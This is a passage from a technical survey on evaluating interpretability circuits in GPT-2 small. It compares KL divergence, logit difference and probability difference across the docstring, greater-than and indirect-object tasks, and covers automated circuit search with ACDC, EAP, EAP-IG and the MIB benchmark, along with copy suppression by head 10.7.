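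Suppose a function's arguments are files, obj, state, size, shape and option, and the docstring has already described state and size. The next line should describe shape, which follows size in the list. A model could also find the next name by counting lines or by avoiding names that have already appeared twice. Heimersheim and Janiak added arguments, here files, obj and option, so that these shortcuts would give the wrong answer. The model then picked the right name in 56% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing among the six arguments.

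The docstring circuit has eight heads. A head in the second layer and then one in the third carry information about "size" to the position of "shape", so that this position records the argument before it. At the final ":param", the same second-layer head acts as an induction head and retrieves "size", which followed the previous ":param". Two heads in the last layer match these two pieces of information, attend to "shape" and copy it into the prediction. The other four heads have supporting roles.

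Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to explain how the model chooses among the names, not why it expects a name. They therefore used logit difference, and their corrupted prompts changed the names but kept the docstring's layout. Both choices exclude the general expectation of a name from the explanation, as in the indirect-object task.

With several wrong names to choose from, they compared the right name with the strongest of them:

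LD = z(right name) − max z(w), where w runs over all the wrong names.

The wrong names include the other arguments and the names in the corrupted prompts. The wrong name with the highest logit can differ between the model and the circuit.

A circuit whose logits for the names vary at random tends to score below zero on this scale, because the highest logit among many wrong names usually exceeds the right name's. An example prompt in Miller and colleagues' paper has 13 wrong names. If all 14 logits had the same average and varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean logit difference would be about −1.7. A negative score therefore does not necessarily mean that a circuit is biased towards wrong names.

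### Five docstring circuits

Heimersheim and Janiak tested their circuit by resampling the outputs of all the other heads, which left every connection among the eight heads intact. They had no software for removing single connections. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the more specific 37-edge circuit from the published description and tested both versions. Two of the eight heads were irrelevant on these prompts, so the 37-edge circuit omits them. The table also includes three circuits from Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, which removes edges that have little effect on a chosen measure.

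| | Edges | KL divergence in nats | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Search by KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Search by logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-specified edges | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Search by KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

KL divergence and logit difference rank the five circuits in the same order, but they differ in how good they make each one look. The 37-edge circuit has a divergence of 1.1 nats, which means it typically gives a token about a third of the probability the model does. Its logit difference recovered would be −1.6 / 0.48, or about −330%, which is hard to interpret because the model's own logit difference of 0.48 is so small.

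A circuit's score is easier to interpret against a baseline. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, normalises scores by the full model's results on the original and corrupted prompts, and marks a score as invalid if those two results are nearly equal or in the wrong order. If the docstring model had a mean logit difference of −4 on the corrupted prompts, the 37-edge circuit would score 54%, but with a baseline of −2 it would score 16%. Both baselines are invented, but a strongly negative one is plausible because the corrupted prompt lacks the right name and contains wrong names that count as rivals.

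The eight heads look better by accuracy than by their logit difference of −0.62. In Heimersheim and Janiak's test, the heads picked the right name in 42% of cases, which is 64% of the way from guessing to the full model's 56%. A circuit can be right this often and still have a negative average logit difference, because the difference is negative on every prompt where any wrong name scores higher than the right one. Unlike accuracy, the average also depends on how much higher that name scores.

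The logit difference is almost 1 lower for the 37-edge circuit than for the eight-head circuit, although the target is the same. The heads evidently use connections that are missing from the written explanation. Miller and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when the target was accuracy. When they ablated individual edges, the circuit did much better if they replaced activations with averages than if they used activations from another prompt. They argue that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted the circuit more if they had run the first test, and considerably less if they had run the second. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions also changed the score a lot, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. The probability of the right name varied widely between prompts.

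### A circuit that beats its model

The 258-edge circuit has a mean logit difference of 0.58, higher than the full model's 0.48. If higher is better, as Conmy and colleagues assume in their table, this circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain. No circuit can outperform the model on KL divergence, because that metric measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the model's own.

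The same change to a model's output can count as both a success and an error, depending on the metric. Suppose, for example, that the model gives the right name a probability of 0.50, the strongest wrong name 0.30 and everything else 0.20. A circuit that moves 0.20 from the wrong name to the right one raises the logit difference from 0.51 to 1.95 and lowers the loss on the right name from 0.69 to 0.36 nats. The circuit does the task better than the model, but it no longer reproduces the model's uncertainty, and its KL divergence from the model is 0.16 nats.

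The conflict partly comes from treating logit difference as something to maximise. A researcher could instead measure the distance from the model's value, so that an overshoot counts as an error, as it does with KL divergence. The 258-edge circuit would then be off by 0.10 and the 98-edge circuit by 0.16. But errors on different prompts can still cancel if the distance is measured between averages.

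If the averages described a single prompt, raising the logit difference from 0.48 to 0.58 would barely change the split between the right name and its strongest rival, and would add only about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence. The circuit's actual divergence is 0.33 nats, so nearly all of it must come from other tokens or from differences on individual prompts that cancel out in the average.

As in the indirect-object circuit, leaving out components that work against the right answer can make a circuit outperform the full model. When Heimersheim and Janiak removed two such heads from the full model, its accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Senthil Kumar similarly explains that circuits can recover more than 100% of the logit difference because replacing activations outside the circuit can remove distracting influences. Of the four tasks in that study, agreement was the only one where the typical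 circuit was more accurate than the original model, at 77.7% against 76.4%, and it also had the highest median KL divergence, 0.254 nats. For docstrings, the median was 0.089 nats and the circuits were 99.4% accurate, though these circuits came from retrained models.

### Completing a year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense as the next token. The sentences used 120 nouns for events that can last for years. They used only start years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into two two-digit tokens, because the model would not normally complete other years in two steps.

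No single token is the right answer here, so comparing two logits would be arbitrary. Hanna and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of all the valid and all the invalid answers. With YY for the last two digits of the start year,

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY, where y is a two-digit number.

The probability difference lies between −1 and 1. Unlike logit difference, it falls when probability moves from the numbers to other words. If a circuit cut the probability of every two-digit number to a quarter of its original value, as circuit A did with the names in the worked example, the probability difference would also fall to a quarter.

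Seven attention heads in the circuit bring information about the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs use it to raise the logits of later years. For ablation, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01 and fed this version to all paths outside the circuit.

Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and the circuit had 72.7%, or about 89% of the model's. In the reverse test, where the circuit received the 01 sentences and the rest of the model received the originals, the probability difference was −36.6%, so the circuit is also necessary for the behaviour. If −36.6% is the bottom of the scale, the circuit recovers 92% of the probability difference.

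Hanna and colleagues also tried the circuit on related prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance when the sentence gave the start and end of an event in a different form, and 88.9% when it gave a price range. On a sequence of increasing numbers it recovered 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% after they added another MLP and two heads. They call the first two figures "loss recovery", but the measure appears to be probability difference rather than next-token loss.

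GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. If a prompt gives the year an event ended and leaves the model to fill in the year it started, the correct number is smaller than the one given, but the model still predicts a larger one. A circuit that reproduces this mistake would do badly on a metric based on correct answers but well on KL divergence from the model.

### Do the years hold enough probability?

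Conmy and colleagues tested a 262-edge version of the circuit that extends back to the start of the model. On 100 of the sentences, its probability difference was 72%, compared with 84% for GPT-2 small, so it recovered 86% of the model's difference. Its KL divergence from the model was only 0.078 nats, so it typically gives a token about 92% of the probability that the model gives it.

One possible reason for the agreement is that two-digit numbers hold most of the probability. Write V for the total probability of the valid numbers, W for the invalid ones and O for all other tokens. Since V + W + O = 1 and the probability difference is V − W,

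O = 1 − V − W ≤ 1 − (V − W).

Other tokens therefore get at most 16% of the model's probability on average and at most 28% of the circuit's. In the indirect-object task, they get about half of the model's probability.

The drop from 84% to 72% is also consistent with a small KL divergence. Suppose again that the averages describe a single prompt. If two-digit numbers hold all the probability in both the model and the circuit, the shift from valid to invalid numbers contributes 0.017 nats. If neither assigns any probability to invalid numbers, the shift from valid numbers to other words contributes 0.040 nats. The shift would account for roughly a quarter of the 0.078 in the first case and half in the second.

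Probability difference counts all valid years equally, so even when coverage is high, it agrees with KL divergence only if the circuit divides probability among the valid years roughly as the model does. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 valid years, while a circuit puts half on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19. Both have a probability difference of 100%, but the KL divergence between them is 0.49 nats.

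Hanna and colleagues used a second measure that is sensitive to part of this division. Cutoff sharpness is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it:

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

A model that always answered 99 would have a high probability difference but a cutoff sharpness close to zero. The circuit had a cutoff sharpness of 8%, compared with 6.0% for GPT-2 small, so its boundary between invalid and valid years was sharper than the model's, even though its probability difference was lower.

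The corrupted prompts also help because they keep the event and the century, so the circuit only has to supply the start year. The baseline can be roughly estimated by assuming that GPT-2 spreads its probability evenly over the valid years, both for the real start year and for 01. The KL divergence between the two outputs is then about 0.98 nats, averaged over start years from 02 to 98. Against that baseline, the circuit's KL divergence of 0.078 gives a score of 92%, the same score its probability difference gets with −36.6% as the baseline. The exact match is a coincidence, but both measures indicate a good circuit.

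The answer set's share of the probability explains part of the agreement, and the rest depends on the circuit and the corrupted prompts. The same circuit could have a much higher KL divergence if the replacement activations did not indicate that a number comes next.

### Matched and mismatched prompts again

In their adversarial evaluation, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested both circuits on a million matched and a million mismatched pairs of prompts. Matched pairs for the year task share the event and the century. In the docstring examples they list, matched pairs share the function's name, the extra arguments and the descriptions, and differ in the other names. The KL divergences, in nats, were:

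| | Docstring, matched | Docstring, mismatched | Greater-than, matched | Greater-than, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.38 | 3.91 | 0.08 | 2.09 |
| Median | 1.11 | 3.66 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| 99th percentile | 4.57 | 8.03 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| Maximum | 9.97 | 12.07 | 0.60 | 5.31 |

The matched means are close to the 1.1 and 0.078 that Conmy and colleagues reported. Even the worst matched pair for the year circuit has a lower divergence than the average pair for the docstring circuit.

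Probability difference misses some of the ways the circuit departs from GPT-2 on the worst-matched year prompts. All ten of these prompts have a start year ending in 20 or 80. After "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", GPT-2's top three answers are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but GPT-2 seems to rank round numbers higher here, and the circuit does not reproduce this. When an event starts in 1680, GPT-2's second choice is 80, which counts as invalid. The circuit doesn't have 80 among its top three, so in this case it is better at the task than GPT-2 but less faithful to the model.

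The docstring circuit's errors are more serious. In one matched pair, the model correctly predicts "tag", but the circuit predicts "result", another of the function's arguments. Logit difference would detect that mistake. In another pair, the model predicts the argument "fields", while the circuit's top three tokens are "value", "str" and "int", none of which is an argument of the function. Here the circuit has also lost much of the model's general tendency to predict argument names, which logit difference is not designed to measure.

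With mismatched pairs, seven of the ten worst docstring results involve the same corrupted function, and in all seven the circuit's top prediction is "file", one of that function's arguments. The circuit is apparently too weak to override the names in the replacement activations. Heimersheim and Janiak's logit difference would also penalise this error, because it counts names from the corrupted prompt as wrong answers.

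The year circuit's increase from 0.08 to 2.09, which would suggest that it depends heavily on the context that matched prompts supply, is doubtful. For one mismatched pair, the circuit gives the tokens 89 and 90 logits of 28.30 and 27.61, almost exactly the model's 28.32 and 27.60, yet the reported divergence is 5.13 nats. For the circuit to give these tokens probabilities low enough to produce that divergence, hundreds of other tokens would need logits almost as high, and there are only 100 two-digit numbers.

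The distribution has a similar problem. If the prompts draw evenly from the 120 nouns and seven centuries that Hanna and colleagues list, about 1,200 of the million mismatched pairs should have the same noun and century by chance. These are ordinary matched pairs, so about half of them should have a divergence below 0.07, but the lowest divergence among all the mismatched pairs is 0.08.

According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, the worst year prompts are those with late start years, such as 1694, because few years are valid after 94 and nearly all are valid after 01. If the model spread probability evenly over the valid years, the divergence between its outputs for 94 and 01 would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0 nats. This would explain a high score if the circuit failed to pass on the start year, but the listed predictions show that it does, since the circuit and the model both give 95 as their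 top answer after 1694. Perhaps the runs that produced the mismatched scores ablated more than the researchers intended. Until someone repeats the measurement, the matched results are the better evidence about this circuit.

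## Automated circuit search with each target

So far, the target has mostly been used to grade circuits that people had already described. In an automated search, it also affects which edges the program keeps. When Conmy and colleagues changed their search target from KL divergence to logit difference, agreement with the hand-found indirect-object circuit fell from 0.869 to 0.589, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

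### How ACDC removes edges

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model and tries to remove its edges one at a time. The user supplies prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
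3. Measure the target again, with all the edges removed so far still corrupted.
4. If the result is worse by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on to the next incoming edge, and after the last one to the next component.

With KL divergence as the target, the condition for removing an edge e from the current circuit C is

KL(M‖C without e) − KL(M‖C) < τ

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. But the threshold only limits the damage from each removal, so a thousand removals that each add 0.001 nats would leave the circuit a full nat away from the model. The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects the result, because it tests each edge against the circuit that remains at that point. In the search for an induction circuit, the results improved when ACDC went through each layer's heads in ascending order instead of the usual descending order.

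With logit difference as the target, the condition becomes

mean LD(C) − mean LD(C without e) < τ

(The paper's general formula has the two terms the other way round. This is presumably a misprint, because it would keep only the edges whose removal improves the score.)

If removing an edge raises the logit difference, the left-hand side is negative and ACDC removes the edge, no matter how large the increase is. KL divergence doesn't distinguish between helping and hurting the right answer. As long as the circuit still matches the model, any change in the output raises the divergence and makes ACDC less likely to remove the edge.

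### Agreement with hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues treated the search as a classification problem, in which each edge either belongs to the hand-found circuit or doesn't. For each threshold, they computed the share of the circuit's edges that the search recovered and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other for many thresholds gives an ROC curve, and the area under it summarises how well the search agrees with the hand-found circuit. They also adapted two older pruning methods to the task and evaluated them the same way: subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components, and head-importance pruning, which ranks components by a gradient.

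The areas below are for edges, and the replacement activations come from corrupted prompts. The task metric is logit difference for the indirect-object and docstring tasks, and probability difference for the greater-than task.

| Search method and target | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC, task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
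| Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork probing, task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| Head importance, KL divergence | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| Head importance, task metric | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

In the published table, the rows labelled "Loss" report the task metric, not cross-entropy on the next token.

ACDC does far better with KL divergence than with the task metric on two tasks, and about equally well on the third. Subnetwork probing benefits from KL divergence only on the indirect-object task, and head-importance pruning does slightly better with the task metric on all three. The evidence for using KL divergence as a search target therefore comes largely from ACDC.

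According to the paper's text, ACDC works better on docstrings with the task metric, but in the paper's table it scores higher with KL divergence, 0.982 to 0.972. With zero ablation it scores higher with the task metric, 0.929 to 0.906, so the text may be describing those results. Both differences are small.

Changing the ablation can matter as much as changing the target. With KL divergence as the target, replacing corrupted activations with zeros lowered ACDC's area under the curve on the indirect-object task from 0.869 to 0.539, a larger drop than switching the target to logit difference caused. On the docstring task, with logit difference as the target and the same threshold, ACDC kept 98 edges with corrupted activations and 177 with zeros.

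The 0.461 for greater-than looks worse than random selection, but the paper's best-known result comes from a search with the same task metric. At one threshold, ACDC selected 68 of the hand-found circuit's 262 edges and no others. The area under the curve can still be poor, because it also depends on results at looser thresholds, and Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the thresholds they tried.

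Logit difference did worse on the indirect-object task than one might expect, given that Wang and colleagues used it to find the circuit. They looked for heads that changed the logit difference in either direction, whereas ACDC keeps only those that raise it.

Agreement with a hand-found circuit is also a debatable standard. Conmy and colleagues expect these circuits to contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Their version of the indirect-object circuit includes every connection between linked groups of heads, so a search that finds only the few that matter would score lower for omitting the rest.

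High overlap with a hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee a working circuit either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked at automatically generated circuits that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components. The smallest such circuit for the indirect-object task recovered none of the model's performance, and the one for greater-than recovered 51%.

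### Circuits that do the task too well

ACDC removes any edge that lowers the logit difference, so it can find circuits whose logit difference is far larger than the full model's. Conmy and colleagues call this over-optimisation. On the indirect-object task, some circuits found with the task metric had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for GPT-2 small on their prompts. A logit difference of 15 makes the right name more than three million times as probable as the wrong one, while 4.11 makes it about 61 times as probable. The extreme values appeared only in circuits with few edges.

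KL divergence penalises an overshoot mildly. If the two names together hold half of the probability, raising the logit difference from 4.11 to 15 without changing anything else adds about 0.08 nats, while lowering it to zero adds about 0.31.

A natural remedy would be to keep logit difference but ask the circuit to match the model's value. ACDC would then remove an edge if

|LD(C without e) − LD(M)| − |LD(C) − LD(M)| < τ

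Conmy and colleagues tried matching the circuit's logit difference to the model's and found it unstable. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4 and the current circuit has 5. Removing a head that contributes 1 to the right answer brings the circuit exactly to 4, so the rule discards a head that it would have kept if the circuit had started at 4. In one run of an early version that maximised logit difference, the value moved between 1.5 and 5.0, so a search can easily cross the model's value. The edges it keeps then depend heavily on the order in which it tests them.

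They also tried removing an edge only if the logit difference changed by less than τ in either direction, regardless of the full model's logit difference. This should keep heads that work against the right answer in the circuit. On the indirect-object task, however, the resulting circuits matched the hand-found circuit even less closely than those found with plain logit difference.

The difference between the targets is clearest for the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. With logit difference, ACDC dropped these heads at every threshold. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. The circuit that contained them was found at a threshold of 0.00398 and had 443 edges. At a threshold of 0.0575, the KL search found nine heads, all in the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand,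 but no negative name movers.

Part of the reason may be that KL divergence responds weakly to such heads. Suppose that removing one raises the logit difference from 3.56 to 4.56 and has no other effect. If the two names hold half of the probability, the divergence rises by only about 0.005 nats, which is above the lower threshold but far below the higher one. The divergence would rise more if removing the head also changed the names' total probability. The search can also lose these heads after it has removed some that support the right name, because removing one that opposes that name can then bring the output back towards the model's and lower the divergence.

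Conmy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed of the measures they tried. It also does not require researchers to choose a wrong answer for comparison. However, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, cite the objection that KL divergence gives too much weight to irrelevant parts of the vocabulary, and they report task accuracy alongside KL divergence.

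Redundancy is a problem with either target. When two edges are interchangeable, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, which is then essential. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a tiny transformer built to contain two interchangeable heads. Chen and colleagues propose searching by denoising as well as noising, so that the search finds both edges.

### Gradients in place of ablations

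ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model. On the indirect-object task, a search that ended with a small circuit took 8 minutes on a data-centre GPU, and some that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. Neel Nanda's edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

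score(u→v) = (a′ − a) · ∇L

where a is u's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input. The gradient gives the change in L for a small change in the input, and EAP assumes that this rate holds all the way from a to a′. With logit difference as the target, L is simply the negative logit difference.

EAP cannot use KL divergence. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the circuit's logit for a token t is

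p_C(t) − p_M(t)

EAP takes its gradient on the original prompt before ablating anything, so the divergence compares the model's next-token distribution with itself. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. The logit difference avoids this problem because its derivative is 1 with respect to the right answer's logit and −1 with respect to the wrong answer's.

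The same argument casts doubt on the head-importance results. Conmy and colleagues' formula for that method also takes the gradient on the original prompt, so all the importance scores should be zero with KL divergence. The reported areas for KL, including the 0.789, must come from a somewhat different calculation or from rounding errors, so they are weak evidence about which target works better.

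Hanna and colleagues get round the flat spot with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, from mostly corrupted to fully original, and averages the gradients:

score(u→v) = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), where the sum runs over k = 1, …, m.

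Here z stands for the embeddings of the original prompt and z′ for those of the corrupted one. On a mix of the two, the model's output differs from its output on the original prompt, so the KL divergence has a nonzero gradient. Only the last step, the original prompt itself, contributes nothing. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP, though three would apparently have been enough. Averaging over the steps can also help with logit difference, since an edge may have almost no effect near the original prompt but a large one further away.

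They then compared the two losses on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Besides indirect objects and greater-than, the tasks were choosing a pronoun for a profession, naming the country of a capital, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a category (after "diamonds, and other", the answer is "gems"). They scored the edges with EAP-IG and by actually ablating each edge, using each method once with the task metric and once with KL divergence. They also ran plain EAP with the task metric. They used these scores to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful.

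They graded every circuit on the task metric, normalised so that 0 is the model on corrupted prompts and 1 is the model on the originals. The smallest circuit to reach 0.85 on each task always came from real ablations or from EAP-IG with KL divergence, never from EAP-IG with the task metric, even though this grading should favour searches that used the same metric.

The advantage varied by task. On the indirect-object task, circuits based on real ablations quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. Hanna and colleagues note that this gap appears with logit difference but not with KL divergence. On the category-naming task, EAP-IG with KL divergence had found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges. Neither set of real ablations achieved this, and plain EAP was only halfway there. Hanna and colleagues warn that the KL circuit may have scored well by omitting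 heads that lower the score. If so, KL divergence doesn't reliably protect against over-optimisation either.

Plain EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges on verb agreement. It missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG found with either loss, so how the gradient was computed mattered more here than the target.

Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the score, so an edge that lowers the logit difference ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. When ACDC drops edges that lower the logit difference, then, its removal rule is as much the cause as the logit difference itself. Ranking by absolute value doesn't help with redundant edges, though. If two edges can fully replace each other, removing just one has almost no effect, and according to Chen and colleagues a one-step gradient misses both.

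### Two scores in one benchmark

Logit difference remains common in practice. On Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose it for *MIB*, a benchmark that compares search methods on several tasks and models. They concede that no choice is perfect and write that the metric, like the corrupted input, "defines the task".

MIB compares the right answer to the original prompt with the right answer to the corrupted one. The faithfulness f is the normalised logit difference, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. The benchmark then deals with over-optimisation by keeping two scores. Let C_k be the circuit that a method finds when it may use a fraction k of the edges:

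CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the circuit's logit difference, without limit. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from matching the model, so 0 is best. If all of a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2. If they all had a faithfulness of 0.8, the CPR would drop to 0.8 but the CMD would still be 0.2. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer.

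In practice they measure ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and join the points with straight lines. Half of this range lies between 50% and 100%, so large circuits dominate both scores. A method whose circuits were useless until they included every edge would get a CMD of about 0.75, which is what random selection gets on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A method whose circuits were useless at up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% onwards would get about 0.01. A very low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method finds good circuits small enough for a person to study.

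One method in the benchmark, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, is trained on KL divergence but graded on logit difference. It learns which edges to keep by minimising the divergence while penalising the number of edges. On the indirect-object task it had a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and the larger Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the same as EAP-IG with logit difference. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen it did somewhat worse than EAP-IG, at 0.20 against 0.14. It was less competitive on CPR, which Mueller and colleagues expected, because a search that preserves the model's behaviour doesn't favour components that raise the score. The methods differ in more than their targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target, but a search by KL divergence can evidently find circuits that match the model's logit difference.

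The ablation used during the search made a larger difference. With EAP, the logit difference and the final test held fixed, the CMD for GPT-2 small was 0.03 when the search used activations from corrupted prompts, 0.28 with average activations and 0.29 with optimal ablation. The final test also used corrupted prompts, which favours searches that did the same.

MIB also includes a test on a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, which avoids the dispute over hand-found circuits. The area under the ROC curve was 0.74 for uniform gradient sampling and 0.71 for EAP-IG, so here too the two targets led to similar results. Ablating each edge separately scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random selection, although the same procedure had the best CMD on GPT-2 small.

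### Growing a circuit to 100%

Some researchers use logit difference to decide when to stop searching. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small language models judge whether a worked sum is "valid" or "invalid". They ranked edges by EAP, started with the top 100 and added 20 at a time until the circuit recovered between 99% and 101% of the logit difference between the two words. The resulting circuits had 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of all edges.

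Logit difference suits a question with two possible answers. But reaching 100% is the condition for stopping the search, so it doesn't measure how good the search was. The size of the circuit is more informative. The stopping rule also doesn't constrain the rest of the output, so Circuit A in the worked example would have met it while predicting a different word than the model does.

The score might also reach 100% and then move away from it, because a high-ranking edge can lower the logit difference as well as raise it. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched separately on eight prompt templates and kept the edges that recurred, which gives some protection against such accidents. For one type of error, the 53 edges common to all eight circuits in Qwen-2.5-1.5B recovered nearly 100% on average across the templates.

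Bertolazzi and colleagues average the percentages for individual prompts, so small denominators can distort their result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends averaging the numerators and denominators separately, then dividing. In one example from the verb-agreement task, a circuit with 31 edges missed the model's value by 27%, and a larger circuit for the same prompt missed it by about 8,000%. The worst percentages usually occurred on prompts where the full model barely responded to the corruption, and the absolute errors on those prompts tended to be smaller. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only prompts that the models judged correctly, which makes tiny denominators less likely but doesn't rule them out.

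The 2026 paper also proposes CEAP, a correction to EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope, even if the activation moves mostly where the slope is small. Suppose an activation moves by 0.1 in a step where the slope is 10 and by 0.9 in a step where the slope is 0. The actual effect is 0.1 × 10 = 1, but EAP-IG gives 1 × 5 = 5. CEAP multiplies each slope by the movement in that step and gets 1. When the researchers repeated the search on fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

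The main experiments used logit difference or probability difference. The researchers also ran some with KL divergence and report no qualitatively different results, so the instability does not seem specific to one target.

The wording of the prompts had a much larger effect. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups of templates that shared almost no edges. In one test, the researchers ran the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". On this second prompt, the probability difference in favour of the right verb form was 0.120 for the full model and 0.072 for the prompt's own circuit. With the borrowed circuit it was −0.224, meaning the wrong form was more probable.

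## One attention head explained over ordinary text

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer, counting both from zero) is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Automated searches tend to miss these two heads. On the prompts about Mary and John, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that it would do this to almost any name: for 98% of the names they fed through the head's weights, the name was among the five tokens whose logits would fall most, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that such heads help the model hedge, so that its cross-entropy loss isn't too high when it makes a mistake.

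In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what the head does on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head has one main role on this text, and that this role lowers the model's average loss.

### Copy suppression

The role, which they call copy suppression, has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
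2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without head 10.7, the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

On the indirect-object task, the name movers copy "Mary" into the prediction, and head 10.7 responds as it would to any other copied token. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the head with input from a prompt about unrelated people, the head attended almost equally to the two names.

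This also helps explain why disabling all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%. If nothing copies "Mary", the negative heads have little to suppress, so they stop lowering the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components to the two negative heads.

To find out how common copy suppression is in ordinary text, they sampled from the 5% of positions where removing head 10.7 raised the loss most. These positions account for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream as if the model ended there, to read the model's predictions just before the head. A case counted as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the ten strongest predictions at that point, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered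 most. 80% of the sample met all three conditions. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppresses a second "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

The head's weights fit the same account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token would put that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words like "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance in a text is little reason to predict them again.

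### Removing everything else from the head

The main test removes everything the head does except copy suppression and measures how much of its effect remains. At each position, the researchers modified the weighted sum of vectors that makes up the head's output:

1. Rank the tokens in the text so far by how strongly the model predicts each of them just before the head.
2. Keep the vectors from the top 5% of these tokens and replace the others with averages.
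3. Reduce each remaining vector to its component along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and discard this component too if it would raise that token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", this leaves the head's push against "love" and removes nearly everything else.

The test covers only the head's direct effect, meaning what its output does to the logits without passing through later components. Most of the head's effect on the loss takes this route. With M for the full model, S for the model in which the head can only suppress copies, and A for the model in which an average replaces the head's direct effect,

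effect explained = 100% × [1 − mean KL(M‖S) / mean KL(M‖A)]

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head could use gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write gave 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from the third step. This may be partly because the head often also suppresses related forms of a word. For example, after "prisons" appears in a text, the head can suppress "prison" even more than "prisons". The third step keeps this effect only to the extent that the two words' unembedding vectors overlap.

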